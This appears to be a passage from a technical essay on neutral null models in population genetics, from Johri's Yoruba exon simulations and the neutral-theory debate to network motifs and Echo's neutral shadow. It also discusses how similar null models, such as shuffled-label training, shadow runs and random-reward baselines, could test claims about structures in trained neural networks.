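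Johri and colleagues therefore chose 465 isolated exons, the stretches of a gene that the cell keeps in the final RNA copy. They measured variation inside each exon, just beside it and further away. Their model had seven unknowns: the population size before and after a single change, the time of that change, and the shares of new mutations in four classes from neutral to strongly harmful. They drew 2,000 combinations of values and simulated all 465 exons for each, using each exon's own length and recombination rate. They kept the 8% of combinations whose simulations came closest to the real data on 66 statistics.

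By the best estimates, the population grew from about 7,500 to 44,600 people, beginning about 300 generations ago. Around 50% of new mutations in these exons were effectively neutral, 20% mildly harmful and 30% moderately harmful.

Johri and colleagues filtered their simulated data in the same way as the real data so that the two were comparable. The sequencing project had excluded sites that its machines could not read reliably, and similar exclusions in the simulations made several statistics vary much more between exons. Removing the corresponding sites from every simulation cut the accuracy of the estimates by almost half.

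To check the fit, they simulated the best model ten more times. They compared the simulations with the real data on diversity, Tajima's D, divergence and the correlation between nearby variants, using the full distribution across exons and not just the average. All four distributions matched closely. They still call the model viable, not correct, because other models might fit equally well.

They then ran nine further sets of simulations to test what kinds of positive selection the data could reveal. Beneficial mutations made up 0.1%, 1% or 5% of new exon mutations, and their average advantage in people with two copies was about 0.07%, 0.7% or 7%. When at most 1% of mutations were beneficial and the average advantage was 0.7% or less, the results were almost the same as without positive selection. An average advantage of 7% in 1% or more of mutations gave results unlike the real data. The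 Yoruba data therefore count against frequent strong positive selection, but they can't distinguish a moderate amount of weaker selection from none. Estimating the power to detect a particular sweep requires separate simulations, as in the earlier example of the Florida and Nebraska mice.

A researcher should complete these steps before looking for individual genes that the baseline can't explain. The baseline simulations can also be used to set the threshold for that search. If the baseline is right and one in 10,000 simulated windows passes the threshold, a scan of 5,000 real windows should give about 0.5 false positives on average.

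### Ranking the most unusual regions

Many genome scans report the most extreme 1% of windows without testing them against a baseline. In a genome of 10,000 windows, this always gives 100 candidates. If there have been no recent sweeps, all 100 are false. If there have been 20 sweeps and half of them rank in the top 1%, 90 of the 100 are false. If there have been 500, the list misses at least 400. The ranking alone can't distinguish these cases. A test against a baseline can return no candidates.

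Comparing windows with one another does not remove the effects of population history, although researchers often choose this method because they do not trust any available model of that history. A bottleneck makes the most extreme windows more extreme, and a list of windows with low diversity will include many where low recombination has strengthened background selection. It would be better to rank windows by how far their diversity differs from the value expected under background selection. When Comeron did this, several regions of the fruit-fly genome had less diversity than predicted, which suggests recent sweeps. Many others had more, which suggests balancing selection. A ranking by raw diversity can miss these regions because background selection lowers their diversity.

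### Whether neutrality is still the right default

How much selection to include in the baseline is part of a larger dispute about the neutral theory. Kern and Hahn argued in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* (2018) that genome data had overwhelmingly rejected the theory. McDonald–Kreitman tests suggest that positive selection drove about half of the amino-acid substitutions in fruit flies. In most of the plant and animal species examined, genetic variation is lower where recombination is lower, which is hard to explain without selection. Kern and Hahn infer that selection at nearby sites affects almost every site in every species. If so, variation is seldom at the balance between mutation and drift that they consider central to the theory.

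Jensen, Payseur and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on*, reply that Kern and Hahn define the theory too narrowly. The fruit-fly estimates concern proteins, and less than 2% of the human genome codes for protein. Harmful mutations can produce the link between variation and recombination, and the theory has always treated such mutations as common. Neither background selection nor sweeps change the rate at which neutral mutations reach fixation. Both reduce the effective population size of the affected region, at least approximately, which gives drift a larger role. Jensen and colleagues add that recombination may itself cause mutations, but Kern and Hahn had already answered that point for fruit flies, where divergence does not depend on the recombination rate.

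Part of the disagreement is over the word "neutral". A mutation can have no effect on fitness while selection on nearby mutations strongly affects its frequency. Jensen and colleagues emphasise that many mutations have no effect of their own, while Kern and Hahn emphasise the influence of selection on nearby mutations.

In practice the two sides are closer. Kern and Hahn accept a neutral null where there is little alternative, and they want future models to combine population history, purifying selection and sweeps. Jensen and colleagues want a null that includes population history and purifying selection, along with its effects on neighbouring sites, and they treat sweeps as rare additions. If sweeps are frequent, researchers who leave them out of the baseline will attribute their effects to something else. Kern and Hahn call the result "nonadaptive storytelling", meaning population histories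 so elaborate that they hide all signs of selection. Jensen and colleagues warn of "adaptive story-telling", because if sweeps are rare, a null that is too simple will lead researchers to infer sweeps that never happened.

Whether a baseline should include sweeps may depend on the species. Elyashiv and colleagues' results suggest that a fruit-fly baseline without sweeps is incomplete. For the Yoruba, such a baseline fits well, but the fit doesn't rule out weaker positive selection. In either species, the null for testing whether a particular gene had a sweep must have no sweep at that gene, but it can include sweeps elsewhere.

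### Changing environments and interacting sites

As described in the first chapter, Jianzhi Zhang's group proposed in 2025 that around 1% of protein-changing mutations are beneficial, but that most of these disappear when the environment changes. Take a mutation with a 1% advantage in a population of 10,000. If it isn't lost by chance while it is still rare, it will reach a frequency of roughly a quarter after 500 generations. If the environment then changes and the advantage becomes a 1% disadvantage, selection will almost certainly eliminate it.

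Such a mutation adds nothing to divergence, but while it lasts it adds to nonsynonymous polymorphism and so lowers α. A population could therefore be constantly under positive selection without ω or α showing it. The Yoruba data do not rule out moderately beneficial mutations that are this common, although Johri and colleagues simulated only advantages that stay constant.

Most neutral models also treat sites as independent, but amino acids in a protein interact, as they do in the fruit-fly protein Trio. Interactions can cause entrenchment, where later substitutions depend on an earlier one and make reversing it harmful. Biologists have often attributed entrenchment to adaptation, but some simulations suggested that neutral evolution would produce it too. Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, found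 that those simulations allowed changes that were probably not neutral.

The simulations scored each sequence with a statistical model of which amino acids occur together, built from 26,346 versions of a protein segment found in receptors for hormones, neurotransmitters and light. A change that suits a light receptor could therefore be scored as acceptable in a hormone receptor. For each of 78 human versions of the segment, Schmelkin and colleagues scored the same protein in up to 100 vertebrate species. They treated the range of these scores as the limit of neutral change. In the original type of simulation, a sequence could leave its range within three substitutions.

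When the team blocked every substitution that took a sequence outside its range, little entrenchment remained. In one receptor, an average of 52 positions changed, and reversing a single position took the score out of range only 3.4% of the time. In one set of simulations, interactions still made the number of substitutions vary between lineages about 20% more than the independent-sites model predicts, so a modest excess of this kind is not enough to reject neutrality.

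The limit also rests on the assumption that all the differences between species in the same protein are neutral, so any past adaptation would have widened the range. The score is also only a substitute for fitness. Schmelkin and colleagues therefore treat strong entrenchment as a possible sign of non-neutral evolution, which could mean adaptation, a change in the protein's function or a different form of purifying selection.

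## Neutral models for traits, wiring diagrams and simulated organisms

Body size, gene activity and brain wiring have no synonymous sites to serve as a reference class. To test whether selection shaped them, biologists need another way to find out what chance would have produced. They can calculate this for a measurable trait, but for networks and simulated organisms they usually generate random versions on a computer.

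### How far a trait drifts

Suppose that mutations affecting a trait arise at a rate of U per copy of the genome per generation, and that one copy of such a mutation changes the trait by an amount a. Each individual has two copies of the genome, so every generation new mutations add a variance of

Vm = 2U × (average of a²)

to the trait. Geneticists call this the mutational variance. If the mutations are neutral, U of them reach fixation per generation whatever the population size, by the argument in the first chapter. Each of these shifts the population's average by 2a, since everyone then has two copies. The averages of populations that separated t generations ago should therefore have a variance of

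U × t × (average of (2a)²) = 2Vm × t

and the difference between two species should have a variance of 4Vm × t.

A rate test compares the observed difference with this prediction. For example, if Vm is 0.001, in units where genetically identical individuals have a variance of 1, and two species split a million generations ago, drift alone gives their difference a standard deviation of about 63. If they differ by only 3, drift alone would produce a difference this small or smaller about 4% of the time, which suggests stabilising selection, which favours intermediate values over extremes.

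It is much harder to show that a trait changed faster than drift, because the difference would have to exceed 124. If selection had moved the trait by 20 within a few thousand generations and then held it there, the test would not detect the selection.

With many species, biologists can look at how the differences build up. Under drift, the variance grows in a straight line with time, a pattern called Brownian motion. The usual alternative adds a pull towards an optimum. If a species' average moves back by a fraction k of its distance from the optimum each generation, the variance is

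2Vm × (1 − e^(−2kt)) / (2k)

which at first grows as under drift and then levels off at Vm/k. With a k of 0.0001 and the same Vm, it levels off at 10, whereas drift would reach 2,000 after a million generations.

*Comparative transcriptomics across 14 Drosophila species reveals signatures of longevity* found such a plateau for gene activity in fruit flies. It also cites studies of mammals, especially primates, in which the activity of many genes diverged linearly over time. Neither shape is enough to distinguish selection from drift. A trait that can't go beyond some physical limit will also reach a plateau, and selection toward an optimum that wanders at random will also produce a straight line. The slope of the line is more informative, because drift predicts its value as well as the line's shape.

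Populations of one species often exchange migrants, so no single t applies to them. The usual test for them uses neutral DNA markers instead. FST is the share of the genetic variation at these markers that lies between populations. QST is the equivalent for a trait:

QST = VB / (VB + 2VW)

where VB is the genetic variance between population averages and VW the heritable variance within populations. When FST equals F, drift makes VB proportional to 2F and VW proportional to 1 − F, so QST should also equal F. A higher QST suggests that selection favoured different values in different places, and a lower one that it favoured the same value everywhere.

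Suppose FST is 0.1, VW is 1 and VB is 0.5, which gives a QST of 0.2. Under drift, VB should be about 0.22. Even if FST and VW were known exactly, chance would produce a VB of 0.5 or more about 6% of the time with five populations, and about 0.1% of the time with 20. The biologist also has to raise the populations in the same conditions. Otherwise, differences caused by food or climate will look genetic.

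### Mutation-accumulation lines

Geneticists measure Vm by breeding organisms with almost no selection. They start several lines from one ancestor and found each new generation from one or a few random individuals. Self-fertilising nematode worms need only one parent. According to *Spontaneous Mutations Decrease Sensitivity of Gene Expression to Random Environmental Variation* (Baer and Denver, 2010), drift then dominates for any mutation that changes fitness by less than about 25%. Selection still removes mutations that kill or sterilise the worm.

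Denver, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *The transcriptional consequences of mutation and natural selection in Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much RNA each gene produced in four worm lines that had accumulated mutations for about 280 generations. Mutation caused significant variation in the activity of 686 of 7,056 genes (about 10%). They then compared the lines with wild worms and concluded that strong stabilising selection dominates the evolution of activity in thousands of genes.

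If a hypothetical gene's activity has a variance of 0.28 between lines after 280 generations, its Vm is 0.28/(2 × 280), or 0.0005. Under the neutral model, wild worms whose ancestors separated 100,000 generations ago should then have a variance of 2 × 0.0005 × 100,000, or 100. If the measured variance is 1, something has removed most of the variance that mutation produced.

Four lines give a poor estimate of the variance for any single gene. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a third of the measured value to 14 times it. Even at the lower end, the neutral prediction for the invented gene would be about 32, so this error can't explain such a wide gap. Baer and Denver also point out that the ancestor had not been split into separate sublines, so researchers can't tell how much of the variance between lines came from causes other than mutation.

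Averaging over thousands of genes helps less than one might expect, because a single mutation can change the activity of many of them. *The Effects of De Novo Mutation on Gene Expression*, a study of a single-celled alga, examined 28 lines with more than 2,600 mutations in total, or about 93 per line. On average, the activity of 1,407 genes had changed in each line, or about 15 per mutation.

Studies of fruit flies agree that mutation can supply a lot of variation. Rifkin, Houle and colleagues (2005), in *A mutation accumulation assay reveals a broad capacity for rapid evolution*, found significant mutational variation in activity for 39% of the genome, using 12 lines and 200 generations. This figure may be higher than the one from four lines partly because 12 lines give more statistical power. Huang, Lyman and colleagues (2016), in *Spontaneous mutations and the origin and maintenance of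 quantitative genetic variation*, found much less genetic variation among lines from the wild than a neutral model predicted.

Huang and colleagues inferred strong stabilising selection but noted that it need not act on the traits they measured. If a mutation changes the activity of 15 genes and only one of those changes is harmful, selection will remove the mutation and with it all 15 changes. The other 14 genes will then vary less in activity than the neutral model predicts, even though the changes in their activity did not affect survival.

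*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* applied the same approach to the mutation rate itself. In a mainly asexual species with two copies of each chromosome, the genetic variance of a neutral trait should be 4N times Vm, where N is the effective population size. Stabilising selection makes the variance smaller. The researchers estimated the genetic variance from seven natural strains and Vm from 44 laboratory lines. They had sped up mutation in the laboratory lines by deleting a DNA-repair gene, so they tried three ways of correcting Vm.

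### Wiring patterns and randomised networks

No one can derive the expected wiring of a brain from a mutation rate. In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) proposed comparing a real network with shuffled copies. They counted how often each pattern of connections among three or four nodes occurred, where the nodes could be neurons, genes or species. They called a pattern a motif if fewer than 1% of the shuffled networks contained it at least as often as the real network did.

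To shuffle a network, a program picks two connections at random, say from U to V and from X to Y, and replaces them with connections from U to Y and from X to V, unless these already exist. It repeats this thousands of times. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, so a few highly connected nodes can't by themselves make a pattern significant. In tests of four-node patterns, the shuffled networks also kept the real network's count of each three-node pattern.

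In a feedforward loop, X connects to Y and Z, and Y also connects to Z. In a bi-fan, X and Y both connect to Z and W. In a bi-parallel, X connects to Y and Z, which both connect to W. The table gives counts for gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli* and for the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm counts include only pairs of neurons joined by at least five synapses.

| Network | Pattern | Real count | Shuffled networks, mean ± standard deviation |
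|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Feedforward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 |
| *E. coli* | Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 |
| *C. elegans* | Feedforward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 |
| *C. elegans* | Bi-fan | 127 | 55 ± 13 |
| *C. elegans* | Bi-parallel | 227 | 35 ± 10 |

Milo and colleagues suggested that shared motifs reflect similar design constraints, since both networks process information. A feedforward loop, for example, can filter out brief fluctuations by switching on its output only when the input persists.

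Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, objected that shuffling removes structure that selection didn't cause, as well as the effects of selection. Neurons mostly connect to their neighbours, so if X connects to Y and Z, then Y and Z are probably close to each other and likely to be connected, forming a triangle. Shuffling doesn't take distance into account, so the shuffled networks contain too few triangles.

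To demonstrate this, they placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance. The procedure didn't favour any pattern, yet the network had a significant excess of all three motifs found in the worm when compared with 2,000 shuffled copies.

They also grew networks by attaching each new node preferentially to well-connected ones. Feedforward loops were significantly over-represented when connections ran from older nodes to newer ones, and significantly under-represented when their directions were random. A researcher using the standard test could conclude that selection favoured the loop in the first case and opposed it in the second.

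Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of Science with *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. Two of them, Itzkovitz and Alon, then derived formulas in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks* for how many of each pattern distance alone would produce. For 900 nodes with an average of two outgoing connections each and a typical reach of three grid spacings, their formula gives about 42 feedforward loops, compared with 8 after the connections are shuffled. With ten times as many nodes, the count from distance rises tenfold, while the shuffled count stays the same. The researchers agree that distance creates motifs, but argue that these don't match the motifs found in the real networks.

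If connections depend only on distance, there should be three feedforward loops for every feedback loop, in which X connects to Y, Y to Z and Z back to X. This ratio does not depend on how quickly the probability of a connection falls with distance. The worm's full nervous system has about 22 feedforward loops per feedback loop, and the network of strong connections has no feedback loops at all. The three-to-one ratio can change if some neurons have many more connections than others, so Itzkovitz and Alon also compared two four-neuron patterns whose ratio does not change for this reason. That ratio should be two to one if connections depend only on distance, but it is 0.84 to one in the full network and 0.08 to one in the network of strong connections.

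This rules out the simplest distance model for the worm, but it doesn't show that selection favoured particular motifs. Itzkovitz and Alon found that a model in which connections mostly run in one direction, as from sensory neurons in the head to motor neurons, roughly reproduced several ratios in the full network. It did not explain the many pairs of neurons connected in both directions or the ratios among strong connections. They attribute the remainder to biological function, but it could also come from some other feature of growth that the models leave out.

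Recent work on larger brains has identified one such feature. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, analysed 127,978 neurons in a fruit fly and found more two-way connections and clusters than in a null model that included distance. They inferred that spatial or morphological constraints alone did not explain the excess, but their null did not include the shapes of individual neurons. Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture*, showed in mouse cortex that these shapes matter. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, is continuous, so if it reaches one neuron it is more likely to reach that neuron's nearest neighbour too. A model based on distance alone omits this effect.

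Reimann and colleagues built a model in which each neuron's connections spread from neighbour to neighbour, like a growing axon. Once fitted, the model almost exactly matched the observed number of groups in which all neurons are connected in feedforward order, the smallest of which is the feedforward loop. A model based on distance alone fitted less well. The abundance of these patterns is therefore not evidence that selection favoured them, although it may have.

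### The neutral shadow of a simulated world

In artificial life, researchers write programs in which simple digital organisms reproduce, mutate and compete. They can record every birth and death, yet they still need a null model, because a genotype may persist for a long time by luck. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used a null model called a neutral shadow to study Echo, a program by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and exchange genetic material.

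The shadow is a second population that runs alongside Echo without affecting it. Its members have a genotype but no abilities. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, a random member of the shadow reproduces with the same mutation rate, and whenever an agent dies, a random member of the shadow dies. Both populations therefore have the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but in the shadow a genotype can't affect its own survival.

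For each genotype, Bedau and colleagues counted the time steps since it first appeared and called this its activity. They averaged the activity over all genotypes present and subtracted the shadow's average from Echo's. They also looked for the age at which a genotype was equally likely to come from either population, which was about 210,000 steps in one run. They used genotypes around that age to measure the arrival of new adaptations.

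When agents seldom interacted and the tax on their resources was low, Echo's genotypes lasted about as long as the shadow's. With frequent interactions and a higher tax, they lasted significantly longer. At mutation rates close to zero or one, there was no difference under any settings. Without the shadow for comparison, the lowest mutation rates would have looked like a success, because a single genotype persisted in Echo and its activity kept rising, but the same happened in the shadow.

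Bedau and colleagues also concluded that life on Earth shows unbounded adaptive activity and Echo does not. This comparison is weaker because the fossil record has no shadow. They assumed that any family of organisms found as fossils had persisted because it was well adapted. Neutral drift could also keep a family going for a while, and they did not subtract its contribution. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics* later criticised how the test uses the shadow for artificial systems and proposed a modified version, under which a program called Geb did show open-ended evolution.

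### Rerunning the process or shuffling the result

Mutation-accumulation lines and the neutral shadow let evolution run with selection weakened or replaced by chance, while everything the experimenter leaves alone continues as before. In the worms, this includes mutation biases and the effects of genes on one another, which nobody has to know about in advance. Shuffling a finished network, by contrast, destroys every regularity except those the researcher chose to keep, so an overlooked one, such as distance, can be mistaken for an effect of selection. Shuffling the weights of a trained neural network carries the same risk.

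Rerunning the process still requires deciding which features to keep, because selection may have shaped those features too. Adaptation in Echo can change how many agents die, and the shadow run copies that number. Comparing the two can therefore detect selection on which genotypes survive, but not the effect of adaptation on the overall death rate. Selection may also have shaped how far axons grow. A null model for motifs should keep that growth pattern, but then it can't be used to test whether selection shaped the pattern itself. A shadow run of gradient descent would require a similar choice about which parts of training to copy.

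## What could play the part of neutral change in a trained network

The parts of training that a null model should keep depend on the claim it tests. "Training selected this structure" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

### Three claims about a trained structure

The origin claim is that training produced the structure, which was absent or weaker in the random starting weights. The task claim is that regularities in the task produced it, in particular the relation between inputs and correct answers. The usefulness claim is that the structure lowers the loss, so the network would perform worse without it.

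Suppose a network has been trained to sort customer reviews into positive and negative ones, and a probe of its activations classifies a sentence's subject as singular or plural with 90% accuracy. The probe's accuracy is 70% in randomly initialised networks and 89% in networks trained on the same reviews with shuffled labels. Deleting the direction that the probe uses raises the loss by 0.01, the same as deleting a random direction. In this invented case, training strengthened the structure, but almost none of the increase depended on the reviews having the correct labels, and there is no sign that the network's performance depends on the structure.

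A structure can also be useful without training having produced it. Random initial weights may happen to pick out a helpful feature, and later layers may learn to use it. Removing the feature would raise the loss even though it was there from the start. Origin is separate from usefulness in the same way in constructive neutral evolution, described in the first chapter.

When biologists call a feature selected, they mean it spread because of its effect on fitness. For a network, the nearest equivalent is that the structure formed because it lowered the loss. The three claims together don't establish this, since a by-product of learning the task may become useful later. To establish it, a researcher would have to stop the rest of the network from using the structure during training and see whether it still formed.

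### Where the match with evolution fails

In evolution, mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection acts on them afterwards. A biologist can therefore imagine switching selection off while mutation continues. Gradient descent combines the two processes, because the gradient both produces the changes and directs them towards a lower loss. Without the gradient, plain gradient descent would change nothing, so no process would remain to serve as the null model.

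A training run also has only one set of weights. No variants become more or less common, so there is no fixation, no genetic drift and no site-frequency spectrum from which to calculate Tajima's D. Randomness comes from the starting weights and the choice of examples for each step. A researcher can repeat the run with a different random seed, the number that determines these choices, but the resulting networks do not compete or reproduce.

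Weight changes also have no fixed rate that could cancel out the way the mutation rate does in dN/dS. Their size depends on the gradient, which differs between weights and usually shrinks as the loss falls.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, nevertheless connects the two processes formally by treating stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each gradient from a random batch of examples, as selection without a population. Arthur's definition of selection requires random variation, differences in how long states persist, and similarity between successive states. Genetic drift lacks only the differences in persistence, so it is what remains when selection is absent. But Arthur concedes that the gradient biases the variation in a network, which is why a researcher can't remove the selection without changing the variation.

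*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent can faithfully simulate an evolving asexual population, but only with a specific kind of added random noise that represents drift. Ordinary training does not include this noise, which is about equally strong in every direction when the learning rate is constant.

Neutral mutations exist in evolutionary algorithms, which alter networks at random and keep the versions that perform well. Galván (2021), in *Neuroevolution in Deep Learning*, discusses how such mutations could speed up the search. A neutral null is easy to build for these algorithms because the program can keep versions regardless of their performance, but gradient descent has no equivalent option.

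### Function-preserving changes as synonymous changes

Many changes to a network's weights leave its outputs the same for every input. These changes resemble synonymous mutations, but dividing the amount of functional change by the amount of silent change, as in dN/dS, doesn't work for networks. A network with two weights is enough to show why.

Let the output be y = abx, where x is the input and a and b are the weights. Doubling a and halving b changes nothing. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to a is gb and the derivative with respect to b is ga, so the gradient is

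g × (b, a)

Scaling a up and b down by the same small factor moves the weights in the direction (a, −b). Multiplying the two directions term by term and adding gives

b × a + a × (−b) = 0

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the silent direction for any data, so gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, never moves along that direction in this model. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, whereas rescaling the weights changes it, so a² − b² can measure silent movement.

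Real steps have a finite size η. After one step,

(a − ηgb)² − (b − ηga)² = (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²)

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) uses this identity to show that finite steps gradually even out the two weights. The effect depends strongly on the step size. Suppose the loss is ½(ab − 2)² and training starts from a = 2 and b = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, a² − b² falls by about 1.4% by the time ab reaches 2. With a step size of 0.01, it falls by about 0.11%. Both runs learn the same function from the same data, but the ratio of functional to silent change would be about 13 times higher with the smaller step size.

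Noise from random batches does not supply the missing drift, because the gradient from every batch is perpendicular to the silent direction, and so the noise is too (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020, *Neural Mechanics*). The noise does keep g from settling at zero. Even after the network fits the data on average, each batch still has its own g, so a² − b² continues to shrink. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) shows that, in the same two-weight model, a² − b² decays towards zero at a rate proportional to the step size divided by the batch size.

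When Ziyin and colleagues instead added independent random noise to both weights, the weights did wander in the silent direction. This wandering is the closest thing to neutral drift in the model, and the added noise resembles the noise that Grimmer requires. A researcher could add such noise to create a background rate, but would then be choosing the rate and studying a different training method.

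Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also moves the weights silently. With a decay rate of 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, it would reduce a² − b² by about 86% in 1,000 steps. Kunin and colleagues derived formulas for the combined effect of weight decay and finite steps, which matched measurements from VGG-16, an image-recognition network, almost perfectly. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Its steps are generally not perpendicular to the silent direction, so they also move the weights silently, but by a different amount.

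The denominator of a dN/dS ratio for networks would therefore reflect step size, noise, weight decay and optimiser, not a shared background rate.

*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) confirms that each gradient step is perpendicular to the silent directions at the point where it starts. In larger networks, however, many such steps can add up to a silent change. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give an example with two layers of four weights each, which has four independent silent directions but only three conserved quantities. Similarly, a car can't move sideways at any instant but can still end up to one side of where it started. This silent movement depends on the route that training takes, and so on the task, which also makes it unsuitable as a background rate.

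Weights that do nothing are also a poor reference class, because under gradient descent they can be the ones that change least. DNA without a function tends to change faster than useful DNA, but a weight attached to an input that is always zero receives no gradient and keeps its starting value unless weight decay shrinks it.

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, looked for neutral drift directly. They trained an 83-parameter network to classify iris flowers and found that copies with almost identical starting weights moved apart, even though their losses fell in the same way. One possible explanation was a random walk among weights that barely affect the loss. A random walk of 10,000 equal steps typically ends only about 100 step lengths from its start, so drifting weights should have travelled far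 but ended up close to where they began. They found no such weights. Net movement rose in proportion to distance travelled, and they concluded that simple neutral drift was unlikely. But they calculated every gradient from the full dataset, so there was no random noise to drive such a walk. The result might differ with random batches.

### Comparing seeds and tasks

A researcher could adapt the McDonald–Kreitman test to trained networks without counting weight changes, though this adaptation has no derivation like the one for genes. The researcher would train ten networks with different seeds on each of two tasks. Variation between seeds on the same task would take the place of polymorphism, and consistent differences between tasks would take the place of divergence.

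The researcher then records which features each network has, such as a neuron that responds to a particular texture. Features need definitions that don't refer to a neuron's position, because the fifth neuron in one network has no reason to match the fifth neuron in another. The tested class contains features that the correct answers may have shaped. The reference class contains features that should depend only on the starting weights and on general properties of the inputs, such as brightness. Here are some invented counts:

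| | Consistent differences between tasks | Features that vary between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tested class | 12 | 6 |
| Reference class | 5 | 20 |

At the reference ratio, we would expect 6 varying features to be accompanied by 1.5 consistent differences (5 × 6/20). There are 12, so α would be about 0.88.

The mutation rate cancels out for genes, but other influences may not cancel out here. Even if the answers had no influence, the tested features might respond more strongly than the reference features to a change of images, or less strongly to a change of seed. The researcher can check this by repeating the whole experiment with shuffled answers in both tasks. If the excess remains, the answers did not cause it.

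Features in the same network also affect one another, so only the 20 networks are independent units, and Fisher's exact test would overstate the evidence. Weakly useful features could cause the opposite error. If they form with some seeds and not others, they add to the variation within a task and lower α, as weakly beneficial mutations do in genes.

### A shadow run with uninformative gradients

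One could also construct a neural network counterpart to the neutral shadow that Bedau and colleagues ran alongside Echo. The shadow starts from the same weights as the real network and receives the same inputs in the same order, with the same step size and weight decay. But at every step, the program replaces the correct answers with new random ones before calculating the shadow's gradient. It then rescales the gradient so that each layer moves as far as it does in the real run.

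The program should draw new answers at every step, because if it shuffled the answers once and kept them, the network could memorise them, and the gradient would contain information about that particular set. With new answers each time, the network can learn only how common each answer is. If ten answers are equally likely, for example, it can learn to give each a probability of 10%.

Rescaling is the same kind of compromise as copying the death rate in Echo. The task partly determines how large the real gradients are, so it still has some influence on the shadow. The comparison can test whether the direction of the steps produced a structure, but not whether the task affected how far the weights moved.

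A partial precedent comes from reinforcement learning, where a language model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers have replaced the correct rewards with random ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Without the random-reward run, a researcher might have credited all 29.1 points to information in the rewards.

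Other model families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. When researchers gave it the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. Another explanation involves clipping, which limits how much each update can change the model. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. An uninformative reward can therefore still push a model in a consistent direction, so a shadow run shows the effect of the training procedure without the task, and that effect may be large.

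The starting weights also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two saved versions of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards and got different outcomes. A shadow run that starts from different weights than the real run could therefore give the wrong baseline. If both runs start from a model that has already had extensive training, comparing them tests only the latest stage of training.

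### Ablations and the distribution of fitness effects

The analogy with evolution may fit the design of networks better than their training. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) compares a network's weights to a developing body and training to adaptation within one lifetime. On this view, evolution happens when researchers try designs and keep the ones that work.

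*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) compares changes to AI architectures with mutations in organisms, using 935 ablations from 161 publications. An ablation removes or alters one component of a design and measures the change in performance, much as a geneticist disables a gene. Of the 568 major ablations, which removed a component completely, 68% were harmful, 19% neutral and 13% beneficial. In the organisms used for comparison, 1–6% of mutations were beneficial. After Spiro adjusted for differences in average and spread, the distribution of ablation effects was closest in shape to the distribution of mutation effects in fruit flies. Spiro concludes that the range of possible designs determines the statistics of evolution more than the method of searching through them does.

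The evidence for this is weak. Designers chose which components to remove, often to show that their own additions helped, whereas mutations arise without regard to their effects. For most of the organisms, Spiro had only summaries from published work and generated artificial samples from them, so the close match in shape is partly a match with the curves assumed in generating those samples. Spiro also acknowledges that any system built from modules might give a similar distribution, as software seems to.

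Another problem with the 13% figure is that all the beneficial ablations were extracted by a language model. None of the 140 that Spiro collected by hand was beneficial, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that the model extracted. Spiro attributes the difference to the hand-collected set containing only complete removals, but the difference remains among major ablations, which are all complete removals. About 74 of the roughly 428 major ablations that the model extracted must have been beneficial, a rate of about 17%. Chance can't explain the gap between 0% and 17%. The model may have misread some results, or the hand-collected papers may have been unusual.

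The study removed parts that engineers had designed, so even perfect data could not show that training selected a structure. Its results bear only on whether those parts are useful. The study also has no null model. Its finding that 68% of removals were harmful would be more informative if we knew how often removing a randomly chosen part of the same size does harm.

### Candidate null models

No single null covers all three claims. The table lists the shadow run and the comparison of seeds and tasks alongside nulls that researchers already use. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that together carry out a computation. A random walk is a path made of steps in random directions, which researchers can compare with the path the weights take during training.

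| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised network | Architecture, inputs and the distribution of starting weights | Everything training did | Origin |
| Shuffled-label training | Architecture, inputs, training procedure and how common each answer is | The relation between inputs and answers | Task, for regularities in the answers |
| Training on random data | Architecture and training procedure | Regularities in the inputs as well | Task, including regularities in the inputs |
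| Re-randomised network | Chosen properties of the trained weights, such as each layer's mean and variance | The arrangement of the weights | Origin, for structure beyond the chosen properties |
| Random circuit of the same size | The trained network and the number of components | The choice of those particular components | Usefulness |
| Random walk | The number and size of the steps | The direction of the steps | Origin, for patterns in the path of training |
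| Shadow run (construction) | Starting weights, inputs, settings and step lengths | Information about the answers in each gradient, except how common each answer is | Origin and task, for effects of the training signal |
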